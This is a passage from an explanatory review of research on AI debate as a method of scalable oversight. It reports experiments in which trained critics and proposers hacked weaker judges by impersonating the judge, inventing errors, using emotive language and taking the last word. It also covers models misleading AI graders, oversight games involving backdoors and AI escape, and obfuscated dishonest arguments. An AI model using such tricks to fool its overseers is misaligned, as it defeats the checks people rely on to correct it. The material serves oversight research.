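A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), compared cases in which the critic was right with cases in which it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of solutions it classifies correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the fall. But the researchers suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though their prompts told them to check for themselves. A judge can write out a check and still adopt the critic's conclusion. If so, the judge's accuracy depends on the critic's honesty, and a critic with a reason to mislead the judge might succeed.

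The new results also show how much the choice of baseline matters. On mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 68.2% with consultancy, 74.6% with debate, and 75.0% when it saw only the solution, with no arguments. The consultant had misled the judge, and debate only reversed that effect. On code, the larger Qwen pair scored 66.1% with the solution alone and 83.3% with debate, so the critic did help.

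One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that the method was more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it is not adversarial and said they want to test both kinds of debate under training. Their critic is free to agree, and no debater has to defend an answer it knows is false. The experiment is good evidence that a weaker judge can benefit from a stronger critic that is trying to be right, which is useful for oversight, but it does not test whether a dishonest debater would lose.

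### Human judges and weaker AI judges

In the original proposal, the judges are people, who often have firm views before a debate begins. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether debate can correct such views. In the study, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

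Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not significant. Verdicts given with high confidence were also more often correct. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

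The human result is encouraging but modest. It is stronger evidence that debate improved people's judgments than that debate beats consultancy. The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would achieve and ended only nine points above the consultancy group. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, about a hundred each, and a nine-point difference between two groups of that size could be due to chance.

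AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers then instructed the AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. When the judges started with a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that keeps its false belief may just be following its instructions, so this is a weak imitation of human stubbornness.

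The results show that evidence from one kind of judge may not carry over to another, which matters for RLAIF, where an AI judge replaces the human. They don't show that people are better judges than AI models. Most of the proprietary models started at around 85% accuracy or higher and had little room to improve, and Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate after its decline than the human judges were after their gain.

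### Judge accuracy and the reward for honesty

When experimenters assign opposite answers to equally strong debaters, judge accuracy comes close to measuring the property promised in 2018, that honest debaters beat liars. In other set-ups, accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be equally accurate while providing no oversight.

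They propose a different measure, the agent score difference, which captures how much better truth-telling pays than deceiving:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it. p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that answer in a separate run. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so the model scores somewhat better by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

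In the following invented example, a model answers yes-or-no questions and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The judge's chance of accepting an answer stands in for the probability in the formula.

| Invented case | Model's answers that are correct | Chance that the judge accepts a correct answer | Chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer | Judge accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
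| Older model | 60% | 80% | 80% | 56% | 0 |
| Newer model | 90% | 80% | 80% | 74% | 0 |
| Newer model with more persuasive explanations | 90% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 0 |
| Newer model with a useful critic | 90% | 90% | 50% | 86% | 0.59 |

The judge's accuracy rises from 56% to 74% only because the newer model is right more often. More persuasive explanations raise it to 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) because the judge approves more answers and most of them are correct. Yet a wrong answer still earns approval as easily as a correct one, so the model has no more incentive to be honest than it did at the start. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this case from the one with the critic, where accuracy is also 86% but a wrong answer is much less likely to be approved.

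Jiang and colleagues provide a real example of accuracy improving while honesty was still assumed. Their two models tried to find the exact point on which they disagreed, and they could change their minds instead of defending fixed positions. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the researchers assumed that the models would follow instructions and reason reliably, and wrote that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a similar problem for both methods. The result is useful for getting better answers from cooperative models, but provides little evidence about uncooperative ones.

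Judge accuracy can sometimes measure an advantage for honesty. If identical debaters argue at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever of them has the true answer. The probability the judge gives the false answer is then one minus the probability for the true answer, so the agent score difference contains the same information as the judge's score. The accuracy figures from the story experiment therefore measure an advantage for honesty. Figures from open consultancy, or from debates where the critic may agree, need more careful interpretation.

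Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used Brier scores, a standard way to grade probabilities, instead of logarithms, so the measure equals twice the difference between p_true and p_false. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 out of a possible 2, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. In debate, the judge gave the defended answer a probability about 70 percentage points higher when it was true than when it was false. The gap was 62 points with no arguments and only 14 to 18 points in consultancy.

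Debate therefore has a very large lead over consultancy but only a small one over the judge alone. The measure is also limited because the researchers simulated lying by telling models to argue for wrong answers, and a model trained to deceive this judge might lie more convincingly. An average can also hide individual questions where lying is the better strategy, so the researchers suggest that future work examine the worst cases.

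### Oversight as the gap in strength grows

An experiment with one judge and one pair of debaters measures oversight at a single gap in strength. The promise that oversight keeps pace with capability is about what happens as that gap changes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it.

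They used Elo ratings, which chess players also use. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the overseer succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 76% chance when its rating is 200 points higher. Engels and colleagues had models play against one another and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. As a rough measure of general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and compared it with the game ratings. The slope of the resulting line measures how much a model improves at a role as its general ability increases.

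| Game | Overseer's task | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a secret killer among them | Both roles improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Opponents improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
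| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, opponents stay mostly level | 9.4% |

These success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so a chain of two steps with an 80% chance each has a 64% chance overall. The researchers calculated the best number of steps for each gap, but even with that number, the estimated success rate generally falls as the gap widens. According to their blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success quickly decays to zero by a gap of around 1,000 points.

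Debate is an exception because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so its success rate levels off near 50%. Its 51.7% is the best result in the table but barely better than chance. All four figures are extrapolations, because the tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart.

The slopes are more informative than any one success rate. Suppose an overseer leads its opponent by 200 rating points in some game and therefore succeeds 76% of the time. The same overseer then faces an opponent with 400 more points of general ability than the first. If each point of general ability adds one point to an opponent's rating in the game, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. If general ability adds nothing to the opponent's rating, the overseer still succeeds 76% of the time.

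The first experiment could not have shown whether oversight keeps pace with opponents, because it would have produced the same score either way. Measuring the slope could show this, because we would expect a steep rise for opponents if the promise were false. The overseer's slope matters too, since developers can replace old overseers with stronger ones. If both roles improve but opponents improve faster, oversight that scores well today will eventually fail.

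By this test, debate did well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no harder to judge, and more capable judges were more accurate. Two other question sets gave similar results, while on a fourth neither the debaters' capability nor the judge's made much difference. It would have counted against the safety property if false answers had won more often as debaters outgrew the judge, but they did not. The likely reason, given in 2018, is that when both debaters become stronger, the honest one becomes better at exposing the liar. But the judge still needs some ability of its own, because accuracy that holds steady as debaters improve is little use if the judge is so weak that it can only guess.

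In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often mainly because they wrote more working backdoors. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones. The steep slope therefore reflects better programming more than better deception, although an overseer would still have to deal with the additional backdoors.

The favourable result for debate rests on only 20 questions from each set and on models that were prompted to lie. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, which could change the slope, but many of the models were proprietary and could not be fine-tuned.

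## Training models to win debates

The 2018 proposal was a way to train models, and experiments with prompted debaters can't show how well such training would work. Elasky and colleagues, for example, did not study how useful their critic would be for training. Training might make a critic better at exposing errors, but also better at fooling the judge, because both can earn the same reward.

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported an improvement on reading comprehension questions, where the judge could not see the text and the debaters defended assigned answers. Two experiments in 2026 used maths problems that the judge could see in full, and they let the model choose its own answer. Accuracy rose in both, but in one the critic also learned to fool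 the judge. The judge stayed reliable for much longer in the other.

### The shared design

In both experiments, one model plays both proposer and critic. The proposer solves a maths problem, and the critic argues against the solution. A weaker judge, which stays fixed during training, decides whether the solution is correct. The proposer is rewarded when the judge accepts the solution, and the critic when the judge rejects it.

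| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH, a public set of competition problems | A private set resembling the AIME, an American competition |
| Turns | Solution and critique; a longer version adds a reply and a second critique | Solution and critique; a longer version adds a reply |
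| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the Gemini experiment and discuss the Qwen experiment as concurrent work. Their judge gives eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six of them accept it, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Both teams compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone. They expected the worst results from training on the judge's verdicts without a critic (RLAIF, which the Qwen team calls consultancy) and the best from RLVR, which bases the reward on the correct answers. In the other conditions, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

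The critic's only purpose is to improve the training signal. In a blog post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that they would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. The main measure of performance is therefore how often that answer is correct.

The safety property needs a different measure, which is how often the honest side wins. The honest side wins when the judge accepts a correct solution or rejects a wrong one. The critic is rewarded for every rejection, so it has a reason to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones. If lying is an effective way to win, the judge should agree with the correct answers less and less as training continues. This is a harder test than one with prompted debaters, because training reinforces anything that sways the judge.

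### Measuring the judge during training

A judge that accepts nearly everything can still have high accuracy, so Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. In the following invented example, two judges each assess 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones.

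| Invented judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts almost everything | 74 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 75% | 0.08 |
| Distinguishes between solutions | 55 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 75% | 0.47 |

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. MCC can fall either because a proposer gets wrong solutions accepted or because a critic gets correct solutions rejected.

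### Better answers from a failing judge

In the Qwen experiment, every training method raised the proposer's accuracy on unseen problems. With the weak Llama judge, accuracy under debate fell between accuracy under consultancy and under RLVR, as the researchers had hoped. The methods' results did not clearly differ when the judge was a copy of the debater model, because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start.

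In the longer version of the game, however, the Llama judge's agreement with the correct answers fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, and to endorse the solution in its first turn and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge shifted the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

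Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the proposer learns from differences in reward between its attempts at the same problem. Suppose 80% of its solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so it is right 82% of the time. Then the critic learns to make every solution look bad, and the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is now right 43% of the time, but a correct solution is still 25 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions.

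The researchers suggested that a less reliable judge might be acceptable if developers only care about the proposals. This is reasonable, but it replaces the 2018 claim with a weaker one. The weaker claim is that verdicts will keep favouring correct solutions however much the critic exploits the judge. In the invented example, the advantage of a correct solution has already shrunk from 40 points to 25. If the critic learned to win every time, the advantage would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing. Developers might not notice this if they had no correct answers to check against.

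This experiment is direct evidence that performance can improve while the safety property fails. Anyone who looked only at the proposer's accuracy would have concluded that debate was working as intended.

The accuracy gain is preliminary. The results come from one random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They had also not yet compared the trained critic with a fixed one. They blamed the judge hacking on the rules of the game, which never reward the critic for honesty and give it the last word. Possible remedies include penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an attack is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

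### A judge that held up

Kenton and colleagues wanted a realistic setting in which the model still had to learn to solve problems and critique solutions. They note that the Qwen model had largely mastered its easier problems before training began. The Gemini judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

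Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose to a higher peak and remained there, and the proposer did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Peak accuracy on unseen problems was 72.6% for RLAIF, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for RLVR. With the unrounded figures, the performance gap recovered is:

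PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues consider the stable judge and the lasting accuracy more important than this two-point gain. They needed the correct answers to find each run's peak. A developer without those answers could not tell when to stop, and under RLAIF would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model. Comparing peaks assumes that RLAIF stopped at the ideal moment, so it understates debate's practical advantage.

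The stable MCC is also much better evidence for the safety property than the two-point gain, which could have many causes. If the proposer had learned to pass off wrong solutions as correct, or the critic to discredit correct ones, the MCC should have fallen, as it did under RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from the more reliable judge, which lets the model keep learning mathematics instead of persuasion, but they do not know the exact mechanism.

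Slower training might explain part of the difference. For debate, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer may have had less opportunity to discover tricks. But slower training would be more likely to delay a peak than to raise it. And when the researchers matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the run, which suggests that learning had levelled off rather than lagged behind. A baseline with the same low learning rate would test this more directly.

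There were only three runs for RLAIF, four for debate and one for RLVR. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### What the critic learns

Training had a mixed effect on the critic's honesty. Early on, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Sometimes it pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, and sometimes it complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

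The critic ended up equally adversarial under two different prompts, because under both it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. One prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while the other told it to present the strongest case against the solution. This limits what we can infer from experiments in which a prompted critic is free to agree, because training under these rewards would probably remove that freedom.

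The reward can also override bad instructions. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes admitting that it was supposed to. During training it abandoned the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. This happened under both RLAIF and debate, so it doesn't depend on having a critic, though debate had the higher peak and the more robust judge. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

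In another run, they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented errors, and the judge accepted them as real. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as before. This resembles the Qwen result and supports the view that a proposer can learn from a poor judge, at least for a while.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they mainly care whether the proposer's answer survives the criticism. But the proposer and critic share one set of weights, so the deployed model has also practised discrediting correct work. It might do this only when acting as the critic, or the habit might spread beyond that role. The experiment measured the proposer's answers to maths problems and did not test for deception elsewhere.

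This matters because Kenton and colleagues see preventing such spread as the main benefit of debate for alignment. For example, if training often rewards a coding agent for tampering with its tests, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. If a critic caught the tampering, the agent would no longer be rewarded for it. Whether the critic would learn a similar lesson from its own rewards is an open question.

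### Word limits and extra rounds

The stable result depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues concluded that hacking the judge "is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

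Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all produced similar training, so the result does not depend on one carefully chosen number. But a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, the kind a weak judge most needs help to find. The researchers also needed some trial and error to balance the game, and they knew the correct answers while they did it. Nobody could check a word limit this way on tasks without known answers.

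Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge. They switched off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The model trained with RLAIF hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding one critique helped, but the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Adding a reply from the proposer made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with a single critique. The proposer's replies were also aggressive, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

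This tentatively supports the 2018 theory's prediction that a longer debate can compensate for a weaker judge. The reply brought no benefit with the standard judge. The result covers only two levels of judge strength, so it cannot show how many rounds a much larger gap would require.

The reply may also help explain why the two experiments differed. In the longer Qwen game, the critic spoke last, so the proposer could not answer its final attack, while in the longer Gemini game the proposer spoke last. But the reply cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the short Gemini game and the judge stayed reliable. The tighter word limit, the better judge and the harder problems may all have contributed. Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs suggest that the word limit was especially important, since their critic then dominated the judge much as the Qwen critic did.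 But the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs and kept rising in the Qwen experiment, and no one has explained the difference.

Some results count against the assumption that truth is easy to defend. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic could identify wrong solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

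*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) is a mathematical analysis of learning from debates. It finds that small errors in the judge's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy, and that having the debaters compete can be worse than having them cooperate.

### Whether the critic needs to be trained

The 2018 argument for debate relies on training the debaters. If an untrained critic protects the judge equally well, the benefit comes from having a critic rather than from the contest between two learning debaters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-n selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute.

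The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A judge scored every combination. Choosing the solution that the judge likes best from a random sample imitates a proposer that has learned to win, and choosing the critique that lowers the judge's score the most imitates a trained critic. Suppose there are N solutions, ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). If we draw n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the best, the chance of ending up with the solution at rank r is:

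chance = (r / N)^n − ((r − 1) / N)^n

With 50 possible solutions and samples of 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Raising the sample size, n, therefore selects more strongly for what the judge prefers, and the researchers could raise it separately for each player.

The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was a weaker Qwen model, tested on 28 questions from three areas. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this over-fitting on both programming problems and mathematical proofs written in the computer language Lean. On visual puzzles, selection without a critic already raised accuracy by about 20 points.

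On average, selecting better critiques helped only slightly more than using a critic that simply followed its prompt. Adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Because longer debates contain more text, the researchers also gave the lone proposer more room for reasoning. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra reasoning worked better on proofs.

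Results on some problems differed from the average. Selecting better critiques did help on five programming problems, mainly because the stronger critiques contained a specific case in which the program failed. One program was meant to calculate the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique found no counterexample, and the judge gave the wrong program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique examined three points in a line, with the walk starting in the middle. It pointed out that the program's formula gives 6 and stated that the right answer is 4, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

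The right answer is 5. The walk needs one move to reach an end, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other end. The critic was right to reject the program but relied on a faulty calculation, which the judge accepted. A critic with a reason to lie could presumably have used an equally faulty calculation against a correct program.

A follow-up analysis by one of the researchers suggests that additional critiques seemed useful because averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques gives a more reliable score. This averaging had a large effect. Choosing the most damaging critique had little effect, except on programming problems with a reply.

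These findings appear to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with fixed critics matched RLAIF or did worse. They concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Both findings could be true. Full training can find and reinforce a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Best-of-n selection cannot, because it only chooses among answers the model already produces and treats each question separately. A fixed critic may be adequate for ordinary mistakes but not for tricks that develop over thousands of attempts.

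Kenton and colleagues found other signs that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained on a fifth of the data, models trained with RLVR improved much more on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for models trained with the judge's reward. The same weakness in a judge can be exploited on any question, while a mathematical skill often helps with only some.

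Arcadia Alignment's results are also preliminary. The researchers chose problems that the model usually failed, although a random selection gave similar results. Their method was also too noisy to detect small benefits from a better critic. They say a trained critic might help on harder problems or under more pressure. For now, their experiment supports using critics more than it supports the 2018 argument for competitive training.

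### Judging the judge without known answers

Other studies confirm that a judge's approval can rise without accuracy improving. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about school maths answers, using a format that suppressed its reasoning. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Even when three judges from different model families had to approve unanimously, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

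Zhou found a simpler defence than debate, which is to have the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the solution. The judge then accepts a wrong solution only when it has made the same mistake itself. This reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method is an obvious baseline to compare debate against on problems that the judge can solve. It offers less protection as the judge's error rate rises, so it is weakest in the cases for which researchers proposed debate.

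Researchers also disagree about what makes a judge vulnerable. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) suggests that the judge's own quality may matter more than the gap between judge and policy. Wang trained two small models against several judges. One judge had a larger lead over the model it supervised than another judge did, but its model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were hacked less severely. The sample is too small to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they supervised. Future experiments should vary the judge's quality and the gap independently, because the promise of scalable oversight is about the gap.

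All these measurements rely on maths problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect in subjective tasks. Even in maths, they checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could count as correct. Their judge and policy are also similar models, a setup that may differ from a human overseeing a superhuman system. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so the hope is to begin training before they would do so.

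For tasks without correct answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues show how this could fail. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then used the small judges to train other models. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the stronger judge's ratings fell while the training reward rose, which exposed the reward hacking. When the small judges reasoned first, the stronger judge's ratings rose too.

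The researchers found problems with this apparent success when they read the models' responses. In the case they examined most closely, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to mislead AI judges instead of doing what users asked. It scored about 90% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses a different AI judge, and ranked above several much more capable models. Its benchmark score had improved without even an improvement in capability.

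After fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the stronger judge about equally often on a fixed set of responses, but they had very different effects when used in training. Training produces responses that exploit the judge, which a fixed test of ordinary responses does not include.

Developers could mix some problems with known answers into the training and watch the judge's MCC on those. A fall would be a clear warning, but a steady MCC would be less reassuring because the model might exploit the judge only on subjective tasks, where there is no known answer to check the verdict against.

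## Mathematical guarantees for debate and systems built to match them

Experiments can test whether a judge stays reliable, but only on problems with known answers. A theorem could also cover problems without known answers, because it holds wherever its assumptions do. It also sets a clear standard for partial implementations, since the guarantee applies only to systems that meet those assumptions, whatever their benchmark scores.

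### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a procedure, H, that runs in polynomial time and decides whether a debate supports the answer "yes". In the shortest debate, Alice makes a statement x in favour of "yes" and Bob makes a reply y. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge decide harder problems, up to all of PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. In the board game Go, for example, a novice can't tell which side a position favours, but can count the score after two perfect players finish the game.

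The theorem assumes an error-free judge and perfect play, which may take unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later proved that the judge needs to inspect only O(log n) bits of a debate, where n is the size of the question, so doubling the question's size adds only a fixed number of bits. Debate can therefore require very little work from the judge, and the difficulty lies in what the debaters have to do.

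### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played both debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that a number is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the candidate factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and asserts for each range that it contains no factor. One of these 100 assertions is false. To win, the honest debater must identify it, which requires progress on a factoring problem that neither debater can solve. If the honest debater guesses wrong, the dishonest debater only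 has to defend a true assertion.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge might notice that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring. They were more worried by debates about physics, such as one about icebergs, where honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater supports the wrong answer with a subclaim that would probably be true if that answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

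Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Judges often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step to side with the honest debater. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says probably contains a flaw and the other says probably doesn't.

This is evidence against the central claim of 2018, because here lying is easier than refuting the lie. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. Such checks would probably work if the argument is fairly small, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion.

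*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) offers one way to avoid the problem. Its honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a large software change, they would have to document why every piece of the code works, which would lose debate's main advantage of examining only a small part of the argument.

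### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but no longer requires anyone to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to express sensible uncertainty about her claims.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is "yes". Alice receives a small reward that depends on how much probability Bob gives her answer.
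2. Alice declares Bob's estimate too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims whose truth would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. The protocol compares what these probabilities imply about the claim with Bob's earlier estimate. Alice gains if the estimate was off in the direction she predicted and loses if it was off in the other direction.
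5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the players repeat the process from step 2. At the end, a human judges a single simple claim, and the verdict replaces Bob's probabilities in the comparison.

Alice's average reward in a round is:

weight × direction × (implied probability − Bob's earlier estimate)

The direction is +1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. Suppose Bob first gives a claim a 90% probability, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she gains 0.3 times the weight, and Bob loses the same amount. The weight grows every round, so Alice gains more by exposing a dishonest Bob than he gained in earlier rounds.

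In the factoring example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime, that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one range contains a factor. These statements are consistent. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot find a range where Bob's 99% is a bad estimate, and her obfuscated argument earns almost no reward.

The main theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and uses a stable argument (defined below), her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of levels in the debate and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. The other half limits what lying can earn. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to roughly:

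(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1)

If Alice is right on 80% of questions, she therefore earns about 80% of what she could earn by being honest. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice does as well as she can against Bob's best reply, she will answer nearly all questions correctly.

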